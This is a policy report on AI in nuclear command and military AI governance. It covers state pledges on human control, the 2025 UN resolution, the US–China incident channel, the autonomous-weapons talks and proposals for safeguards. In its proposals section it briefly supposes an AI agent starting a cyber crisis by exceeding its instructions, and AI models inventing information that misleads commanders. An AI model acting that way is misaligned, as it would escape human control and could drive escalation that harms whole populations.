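The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets its Doomsday Clock each January, based on the views of around 20 experts, according to Williams and colleagues. The clock combines nuclear, biological, climate and technological dangers into a single time. Moving it from 90 to 80 seconds before midnight would express more alarm, but nobody could convert those ten seconds into a probability or score their accuracy afterwards.

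Some surveys define events so loosely that the probabilities they give work more like rankings. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* reports that 272 AI experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the definition of catastrophe included $100 billion in losses without any deaths, so a large enough cyberattack would qualify. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and the published figures are averages. A few very worried experts could therefore raise them. A reader commenting on the announcement asked whether the answers would have been much different for risks from all sources. If not, the experts may have been rating familiar dangers in which AI now plays some part.

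### What the numbers imply for the two views

For nuclear weapons, the forecasts support the view that older dangers matter more than AI. Specialists thought that fighting between Russia and the United States would triple the risk of catastrophe, while limits on AI in nuclear command would cut it by a fifth. But most of them answered in 2024, before AI-assisted targeting in Iran and the drone raid on Russia's bombers, and they might give AI more weight now.

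For biological weapons, the new-dangers view has more support, since the 2025 study estimates that AI multiplies the risk by up to five. The later survey suggests either that the real increase so far is smaller or that forecasters do not yet accept one that large.

The 2026 panel's figures are consistent with both views. Subtracting the AI-related risk from the total leaves about 5 per cent by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the remainder is nearly the same, based on the specialists' estimate that AI accounts for 30 per cent of the risk. These remainders are rough, because medians can't strictly be subtracted. On these figures, the older dangers stay about the same, and AI adds between 2 and 10 percentage points, depending on how fast it improves. Not all of the added risk involves weapons of mass destruction, since the panel's question covered any AI-related catastrophe.

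## What governments have agreed about military and nuclear AI

The five recognised nuclear powers have not agreed to limit AI in nuclear command, although specialists in the 2024 nuclear survey thought such an agreement would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Governments have instead issued national statements and voluntary declarations and voted at the UN, but none of these measures lets one state check how another uses AI.

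### What the nuclear states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said publicly that people will control their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements. The table shows them alongside each state's vote on a December 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command.

| State | Commitment | Vote on the UN resolution |
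|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2026) | Against |
| Britain | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (2022) | Against |
| France | The same wording as Britain (2022) | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role", with strict oversight by the top leadership (2026) | Against |
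| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use | Abstained |
| Israel | None listed | Against |
| North Korea | None listed | Against |

Britain, France and the United States have made the broadest promise of human control, because theirs also covers the warning and analysis that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese and Indian statements cover only the decision itself. China could let software judge whether missiles were coming and still keep its word, as long as a person chose the response.

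The American wording has changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference left out those words and added "in all cases". One person somewhere in the process might satisfy the new wording, whereas the old wording required a person at every critical step. The change may be only editorial, though, and the Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation.

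In December 2024 Russia opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Russia is right about that, but the phrase "a decisive role" is no clearer.

Pakistan uses the phrase that Russia rejects. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it also endorsed a text with the same broad wording as the British and French pledge. On paper, Pakistan has promised more than India. But its leaders might have less than a minute to approve a computer's assessment of an incoming missile, which is hardly enough time to check it.

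Israel could hardly promise how it would control weapons that it does not acknowledge.

These are statements of policy, so a government could change its mind without breaking a treaty. They still have some value because a leader who wanted to automate a launch would have to abandon a public position, and officers or legislators who objected could quote it.

The only joint commitment between rivals came on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define the terms or set out a way to check compliance. The Trump administration has since restated the American position in its own words. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was more general, calling for ultimate human responsibility and human control of "all relevant weapons systems".

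### The UN resolution on nuclear command

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and six voted against. The other three opponents were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

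The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks those states to explain voluntarily how they carry out the policies, as far as national security allows, and calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

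The demand extends beyond launch to whole systems of command, control and communications, whether or not they contain AI. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, summarises it as a call for humans to keep ultimate control over nuclear use. That summary is narrower than the demand itself and closer to what nuclear states already accept.

The request to publish policies may apply only to the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, because that is what "nuclear-weapon States" usually means in UN documents. On that reading, the Assembly did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish theirs.

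France explained its vote on behalf of Britain and the United States as well. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) says the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeats the three governments' pledge on human control. The resolution does mention benefits, but mainly for verifying disarmament. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, interprets the complaint as being about benefits for nuclear command itself. The three governments therefore seem to have accepted the principle of human control while protecting their freedom to use AI in warning and communications.

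Russia said it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject because the nuclear states had not yet discussed it among themselves. China abstained for reasons similar to the Western ones. Pakistan considered the resolution too narrow, because AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems, and complained that the resolution ignored differences in how states manage those systems and what they disclose. Pakistan has a point about the scope, since a drone that destroys a nuclear bomber, or software that finds a hidden launcher, is not part of a nuclear command system.

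Some supporters worried that demanding human control of nuclear weapons could suggest that the weapons are acceptable as long as people control them. Zimbabwe (2025) said it had voted for the resolution, but "not as a license for any use or threat of use".

The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands". RSIS still calls it significant because it gives governments a regular place to discuss the subject. RSIS also suggests that the nuclear states opposed it because such texts create expectations. The Assembly put the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

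Two other attempts in 2026 show how hard it is to get the nuclear states to agree. Negotiators at the NPT conference dropped a reference to human control before the conference failed over other issues. On 4 December, 75 countries that have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control of all nuclear arsenals, but the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The treaty binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons.

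### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took a more practical approach at their summit in Washington in September 2026. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. They also scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

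Neither side published a definition of an AI-related incident. It could mean an AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer network or a drone that fires on the wrong ship, and a different office would have to answer each call. The name of the technology is also unsettled. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

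If an AI error caused a false alarm in a warning system, a quick message through the channel could be very valuable. But governments would be least willing to report this kind of incident, because doing so would reveal a weakness in their nuclear command. They are more likely to use the channel for incidents that the other side can already see.

The memorandum on military communication may matter more for nuclear risk, because officials can talk to each other in a crisis without first working out whether software caused it. The specialists in the 2024 survey also expected slightly more from a crisis hotline than from limits on AI, although their hotline would link all the nuclear states and this memorandum covers only two.

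A line of communication works only if both sides use it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the new emphasis on regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two presidents.

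The arrangements were still at an early stage in the autumn. In September the two sides had only agreed to sign the memorandum. A month later, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) described an American–Chinese alert system for AI problems that threaten national security as a proposal.

### Voluntary principles for armed forces

The United States used to lead efforts to write voluntary rules for military AI. In 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. These countries have pledged to use military AI lawfully, test it, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest applications and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They have also pledged to train personnel to avoid automation bias, which few of the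 other texts mention. China, Russia, India and Pakistan have not joined.

The first version of the declaration, in February 2023, included the pledge on human control of nuclear decisions. The final version, that November, left it out. This made it easier for countries without nuclear weapons to sign, but the declaration no longer covered the most dangerous use of AI.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that calls human control of actions informing and executing nuclear decisions "especially crucial". They included the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not China. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration,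 and neither the United States nor China was among them.

American policy changed at the UN as well. The General Assembly votes each year on a broad resolution about AI in the military domain. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against it in 2025, when it passed by 167 votes to 5. In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation promised to reject any UN effort to control AI, calling such efforts "a gross violation of national sovereignty", but said it would welcome talks outside the UN. The summit in A Coruña was outside the UN, so opposition to the UN cannot fully explain the change in policy.

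In the resolution, members agreed only to hold an informal exchange of views, which took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first UN meeting of its kind. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has since opened a centre on AI and security, with money from all five recognised nuclear powers. In October it announced a forum on military AI, voluntary guidelines for companies and a project on armed groups that misuse AI. Its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do.

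Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin conclude in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts grew in breadth and depth during 2025. The number of meetings and resolutions did grow, but support from the strongest military powers has fallen, since the United States has gone from writing such texts to opposing them.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the only area of military AI where governments are drafting rules that might bind them. They are doing so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 members and already restricts landmines and bans blinding lasers. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to urge them to finish preparing for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea were among those voting against, and China abstained. Support was about the same in October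 2026, judging by the Stop Killer Robots headline *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) described the agreement as a first step towards treaty talks. The convention's Seventh Review Conference followed in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, and a clear majority arrived in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording weakened.

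| When | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to clarify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

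The members gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write the text. They will decide afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, says that Russia held out longest. Its delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States wanted voluntary norms. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports Russia's argument that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. A majority of governments held that those laws were written without automated targeting in mind. Austria, Mexico and five other countries led the case for a treaty.

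Russia's argument is partly right, because an attack on a school is illegal whether a pilot or a program picks the target. But existing laws do not specify how well a commander must be able to predict what a weapon will attack, or how long it may search without supervision, and a new protocol could set both limits.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear negotiating mandate. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) described the outcome as a softened agreement to extend discussions. The change is small. The expert group was already preparing "elements" for an instrument and now has to write the instrument, but any single member can still prevent its adoption because the convention works by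 consensus.

Pakistan wanted more, and told the conference that the decision would determine whether the convention was credible. A year earlier, it had abstained on AI in nuclear command. These positions are consistent if Pakistan's main worry is India's stronger conventional forces, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain but a rule on nuclear command would not.

Even a strong protocol would leave out most of the military AI that has caused concern in recent wars. The convention covers conventional weapons, so the protocol would not regulate nuclear command. It also would not cover decision-support systems such as Maven, or drones whose targets are chosen by people, like those that hit Russia's bombers. The protocol would matter more if armies began sending large numbers of drones to search for their own targets near nuclear bases.

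### Rules inside the United States

Congress set out the American position on nuclear AI in a defence law that Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise" certain nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, welcomed the section in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as the first American policy on AI in nuclear command. Encode also notes that the section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

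The part about positive human action applies after the president has decided. It would stop software from launching missiles by itself but sets no standard for the information that reaches the president before the decision. The administration's pledge is broader on this point, though easier to withdraw.

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. Some defensive systems that guard bases against fast attacks are exempt from review. The Patriot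 batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were roughly of this kind.

The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. The American delegation at the UN cited the directive in 2025 as evidence that the United States needs no outside rules.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether a supplier could add stricter limits by contract. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded terms that would allow any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a risk to the military supply chain. The order allowed six months to phase the products out, so Claude could still be part of Maven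 when the strikes started.

On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that today's models are not reliable enough to choose targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that the law and the armed forces should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that a private company should not be able to veto military operations. Both arguments have merit, because voters cannot remove a company's executives, and the Pentagon's rules allow weapons that the model's maker considers unsafe.

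OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order and said it contained similar protections. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation of the company as a risk. Whatever the courts decide, a limit in one company's contract offers little protection if the customer can buy a comparable model from another. The dispute concerned conventional weapons and surveillance, so it left the use of AI in nuclear command unresolved.

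### Control of launch and of the steps before it

Governments agree most about the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No government has publicly claimed the right to let a machine start a nuclear war, and seven nuclear states have said that people will decide. Governments have committed to less about the use of AI in the work that leads up to that decision.

| Step | American, British and French pledge | Biden–Xi statement | US law of 2024 |
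|---|---|---|---|
| Software combines sensor data and reports an attack | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Not covered | No explicit rule |
| Software proposes responses | Covered if "critical to informing" the decision | Not covered | No explicit rule |
| The leader decides | Covered | Covered | Takes the president's decision for granted |
| Forces carry out the order | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

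The UN resolution applies to every row of the table, but it is not binding, and the Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight". According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear states had no agreed definitions or guidelines in July 2026 and were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States agreed in Shenzhen to talk about nuclear risks, which gives the three countries an opportunity to start that discussion.

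Part of the difficulty is that the term "human in the loop" is unclear when applied to early-warning software. The Pentagon's 2012 definition describes a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets, which makes sense for a missile battery. Early-warning software attacks nothing, so there is no target to authorise. A person could be "in the loop" by examining the original sensor readings, reading a summary the software wrote, or forwarding that summary to a superior. These give very different protection against a false alarm, and the American pledge does not specify which is enough.

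Planning raises a similar problem. Software might draft ten attack options and discard nine before an officer sees any. The officer would still choose whether to pass on the tenth, and the president would still make the final decision, so any government could describe the process as human control.

States have reasons for leaving this vague. A precise rule would reveal something about how their command systems work, and a strict one might forbid useful software, including tools that detect faulty sensors. Vagueness also made agreement possible, because Biden and Xi could affirm a principle without settling what it meant for either country's satellites. But a government can comply with a vague commitment without changing anything.

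The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows how little these commitments require. People were in charge throughout, so American forces would have met them all, and none of the texts would have required the repairs that followed.

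## Proposals for further limits and how well they could be enforced

After the false alarms of June 1980, NORAD made practical repairs, such as adding a display of its own transmissions. Several current proposals would similarly turn the promise of human control into practical requirements, which the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls "operational safeguards". So far, governments have agreed only to some new lines of communication.

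### Human control before the launch decision

Su and colleagues want nuclear states to specify which steps people must control. States already describe some of these steps in public. In India, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council advises it. American commands nominate and vet targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. Russia's doctrine mentions receiving data on a missile launch and judging how serious a conventional threat is. A rule about AI could cover each of these steps.

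Some wording could come from the talks on autonomous weapons. According to a 2024 UN summary, states think an operator needs enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its targets and interrupt it. A similar rule for early warning might require that the duty officer can see the original sensor readings and telephone the people running the sensors. For planning, it might require the software to show the options it rejected.

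These rules would address false alarms and bad advice, which a rule that covers only launch would not. *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) argues that the most serious nuclear risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". Daryl Kimball's speech for the Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission.

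Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants China and the United States to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the term for different amounts of automation. Jiang and Melanie Sisson of Brookings, a Washington think tank, published their proposals in its *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

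A precise definition could reveal how a state's command system works. Russia objects even to discussing "forms and degrees of human involvement". States could partly avoid this problem by publishing the general rule and keeping the detailed procedure secret, but their rivals would have to take the procedure on trust. Such a rule would also do little for Pakistan, where officers might have less than a minute to check the readings.

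### A limit on the probability of accidental launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose judging a command system by its results. The United States and China would first agree that AI must not increase the risk of nuclear war, whether or not a human is in the loop. They would then set a numerical limit, such as keeping the chance of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could meet the limit in its own way.

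The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe safety equipment without calculating how likely each kind of accident was. A 1975 study began to estimate those probabilities, and by 1986 the regulator had set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. The regulator compares this approach to requiring a parachute to open above 5,000 feet without specifying the mechanism. Such a rule can still apply when the technology changes, which is useful for AI.

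To estimate the risk, engineers draw an event tree. It starts with a fault, such as software reporting an attack that isn't happening, and branches at each safeguard that might catch it. The chance of an accident is the chance of the fault multiplied by the chance that every safeguard fails. The numbers in the table below are invented. In the second column, the safeguards work independently of each other. In the third, the automatic check uses the same AI model as the warning system, and officers are less suspicious of a false warning because the check confirms it.

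| Event | Separate safeguards | Shared AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Software reports a false attack | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Automatic check misses the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Officers miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Leader orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Accidental launch | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 200,000 a year |

The system with separate safeguards has a tenth of the risk the limit allows. The other has fifty times the allowed risk, even though it has the same number of safeguards and a human at the same two points.

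Experience alone could never show that a real system meets such a limit. Even for a much looser limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the number of accident-free years (n) needed for 95 per cent confidence is:

(1 − 0.0001)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000

If all nine nuclear states used identical systems and pooled their records, this would take more than 3,000 years. For Saltini and Pan's limit, it would take about 30 million system-years. The nuclear states have together gone roughly 500 state-years without an accidental nuclear attack, which rules out only a rate above about 0.6 per cent a year for each state. Most of those years came before modern AI, and a major software update would make the older record less relevant.

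The case for safety therefore has to rest on analysis and on tests of the separate parts. Some of these tests are practical. If officers caught the error in all of 300 realistic drills, that would give 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than 1 in 100. Showing that a leader would act on a false alarm less than once in 1,000 times would take about 3,000 drills, and no president will do that many. Tests of separate parts also can't establish that the parts fail independently, the assumption that accounts for the difference between the two columns.

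Civil nuclear power gives another reason for caution about risk estimates, which may leave out accidents that nobody thought of. Reactors worldwide have run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, with two very large releases of radioactive material, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That rate is about 100 times the American benchmark, though neither accident happened in the United States.

Saltini and Pan admit that states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control alone guarantees. The limit they suggest is demanding. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the median specialist's forecast of a launch in the false belief of an attack works out at roughly 1 in 4,000 a year for each nuclear state, and the superforecasters' at about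 1 in 50,000. If either is close to right, today's systems already exceed the limit by a wide margin, and better software alone is unlikely to fix that.

### Bans on some uses and tests for others

Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept broad bans on military AI, because states want the advantages it offers. They see more hope for a ban on autonomous vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, since none appears to be in operation yet. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a state could call its drone conventional and load a nuclear warhead later. Russia would probably have to limit or abandon Poseidon, its nuclear-powered underwater drone, and has little reason to do so without getting something in return.

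Jiang wants China and the United States to agree that AI may never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. This would prevent an AI agent from starting a crisis by exceeding its instructions, but it would still allow an attack that a person ordered, which the country under attack could also mistake for the start of a disarming strike.

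In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak might be a device that blocks any message from an AI system to the launch equipment. It would not stop a person from reading a mistaken AI assessment and passing it on.

The broadest proposal is a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It appears in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration. About 200 Nobel laureates, AI experts, Catholic prelates and former heads of state adopted the declaration at a meeting on 14–16 July 2026. The declaration does not define "reckless", and every nuclear state would say its own use of AI is careful.

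A required risk assessment could make the word more specific. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes one for the American nuclear command system, which has more than 200 components. Before adding AI to any of them, the Pentagon would test how often the model invents information when given data like what it would handle in use. It would also have experts stage attacks on the system and its operators, and would observe how much people rely on the model when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. That last test would fill a gap in the published experiments, which mostly studied rested volunteers.

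Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would run the assessments, which would be stricter for systems used in warning and decision support than for those that model how warheads age. The AI office and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would also join the council that oversees the nuclear arsenal. The United States could do this without a treaty. But the military would be assessing its own work in secret, and the proposal sets no pass mark. Congress could require one, along with an independent reviewer with security clearance.

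### Hotlines, notices and rules of conduct

The American–Chinese channel agreed in September 2026 has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges it as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. Its value depends on what the two sides use it for.

Jiang proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents. In one scenario, a country's defensive software responds automatically to suspicious activity on its network. The other country takes this for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. A message over the hotline that the first response was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation could give both countries time to find out. The caller could be lying, so the message would help most when the other side had independent evidence to check it against.

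Getting an answer is the harder problem. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A new telephone would not change that, but the American and Chinese governments could agree in advance on a few standard messages that a duty officer may send without seeking approval.

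Su and colleagues think an AI hotline could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan, whose armies already have a hotline and used it to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025. The two countries could also be required to report a malfunctioning weapon within minutes. In 2022 India took two days to admit publicly that it had accidentally fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan. The countries' 2005 agreement on notice of missile tests covers ballistic missiles but not cruise missiles such as BrahMos.

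States could also share methods for testing AI without sharing the systems themselves. Su and colleagues compare this to past cooperation on the electronic locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. Safety methods are easier to share than most military technology, because each side gains when the other has fewer accidents. But a list of tests may reveal which failures a state worries about.

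Rules of conduct may be more practical than limits on what states can build. Su and colleagues point to two Soviet–American agreements as models. One, from 1972, set rules for warships and aircraft that met at sea, and the other, from 1989, covered dangerous military activities, including some interference with command networks. A modern version might require underwater drones to stay a certain distance from missile submarines. Both navies would often be present when someone broke such a rule, so they wouldn't need inspectors. But complaining about a violation would give away the submarine's position.

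### What earlier treaties could check

Governments have tried to control three kinds of weapons of mass destruction by treaty, and the results depended a good deal on what inspectors could find and count.

| Agreement | What others could check | A notable failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Uranium and plutonium at declared sites | Iraq hid a weapons programme before 1991 |
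| New START | Missiles, launchers and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared stocks and chemical plants | Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost nothing, since it has no inspectors | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |

The chemical convention has the most encouraging record. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria's case shows that inspectors can document a violation without being able to stop it.

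Military AI is most like biology because software and laboratories are both easy to hide, and the same ones can serve peaceful and military purposes. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for biological inspections, arguing that they would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. It would probably argue the same about inspecting military software.

For terrorism, the nuclear example suggests controlling materials instead of information. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders would do this for biology, and would protect against people using downloadable models that no developer can monitor. The specialists in the 2025 epidemic forecast expected such a law, together with stronger safeguards on AI models, to remove most of the extra risk from AI. People could get around the law by ordering from a supplier in a country without it,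 or by using a machine that lets a laboratory make its own DNA.

### More time to decide

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly also called on nuclear states to lower alert levels, extend decision time and stop relying on launch on warning. Kimball wants the major nuclear states to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack.

These changes would reduce the danger of false alarms with or without AI. If leaders always waited for confirmed nuclear explosions before launching, a false missile warning could not by itself cause a launch, even if they believed it. Better warning software can't achieve this, and it might make leaders more likely to believe the false alarms that remain.

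If the United States and Russia waited instead of launching on warning, they could lose their silo-based missiles in a real attack. Their submarines could still retaliate, which weakens this objection. A harder objection to answer is that an attack would kill the leaders or cut their communications before they gave an order, the fear that led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. A government that gave up launch on warning would therefore need reliable communications and deputies with clear authority.

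If states store warheads away from missiles, a government that starts putting them back in a crisis may look as if it is preparing to attack, and its rival may hurry to put its own back too. States could reduce this danger by keeping some weapons permanently safe at sea, so that neither side has to rearm its missiles first.

A change is worth much less if nobody can verify it. In 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming long-range missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the targets within minutes and neither side could check whether the other had complied. If warheads were removed from the missiles, putting them back would take hours or days, and satellites or inspectors might notice.

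India and Pakistan would gain little in peacetime from lower alert levels, because they typically keep warheads apart from their launchers already. They would gain more from an agreement not to fire missiles near each other's nuclear command centres. India would give up a useful conventional option, so Pakistan would have to offer something in return, perhaps limits on its short-range nuclear weapons.

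### Genuine messages and false ones

Su and colleagues recommend teaching diplomats and military staff to recognise AI-generated material. This would help with crude fakes, but the next model may not make the visual mistakes they have learned to spot, so it is safer to check where a message came from.

A government could sign official videos with a secret digital key. Anyone could use a matching public key to confirm that a video came from the government and that nobody had altered it. If Pakistan's military had always signed its statements, an editor at the Times of India might have checked General Chaudhry's apparent confession in seconds in May 2025. A missing signature would have been a reason to wait before publishing.

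Signatures would be of limited help. Social media companies compress videos, which can break or remove a signature, and people who want to believe a clip won't check for one. A signature also proves only who issued a statement, not that it is true. On 10 May, Pakistan's spokesman falsely claimed that Indian missiles had landed in Amritsar, and a valid signature would have made the claim look more trustworthy.

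Launch orders already carry authentication codes, so a cloned voice on the telephone should not be able to trigger a launch. The greater danger is a forged announcement or conversation that changes what leaders believe. The Moscow–Washington hotline has carried written messages since 1963, partly because speech is easier to misunderstand. Encrypted text now has the further advantage that nobody can fake it by copying a leader's voice.

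To correct falsehoods, the Indian and Pakistani armies could each promise to confirm or deny, within perhaps 15 minutes, any statement attributed to their commanders. They could also invite the International Atomic Energy Agency to publish radiation readings after any rumour of a leak. In 2025 the agency's denial came two days after the forged safety bulletin. But a government may not want to settle every rumour. India refused during the fighting to say whether it had lost aircraft, and a rule forcing it to answer would have removed a choice it valued.

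### Checking promises about software

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and take time to build. An AI model fits on a storage device, and a state can copy, hide or replace it overnight. Even if inspectors read every line of the software, they couldn't be sure the same version would run after they left.

Inspections can also make the inspected state easier to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that it creates this danger. If no arrangement does both, rivals will prefer an arms race even when both would be better off without one. Nuclear command software is close to the worst case, because an inspector who understands it well enough to find a forbidden function might also find a way to disable the software.

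States could instead check things around the software.

| Promise | What a rival could observe | How a state might still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Officers examine the sensor data before reporting an attack | Published rules, and a drill with a simulated false alarm | Show a specially trained crew |
| No AI system can send a launch order | Launch equipment with no data link to AI computers | Add a link after the visit |
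| No drone carries nuclear weapons | Radiation readings from drones that the visitor chooses | Keep some drones elsewhere |
| Warheads are in storage | Sealed storage sites and empty launchers | Hide extra warheads |

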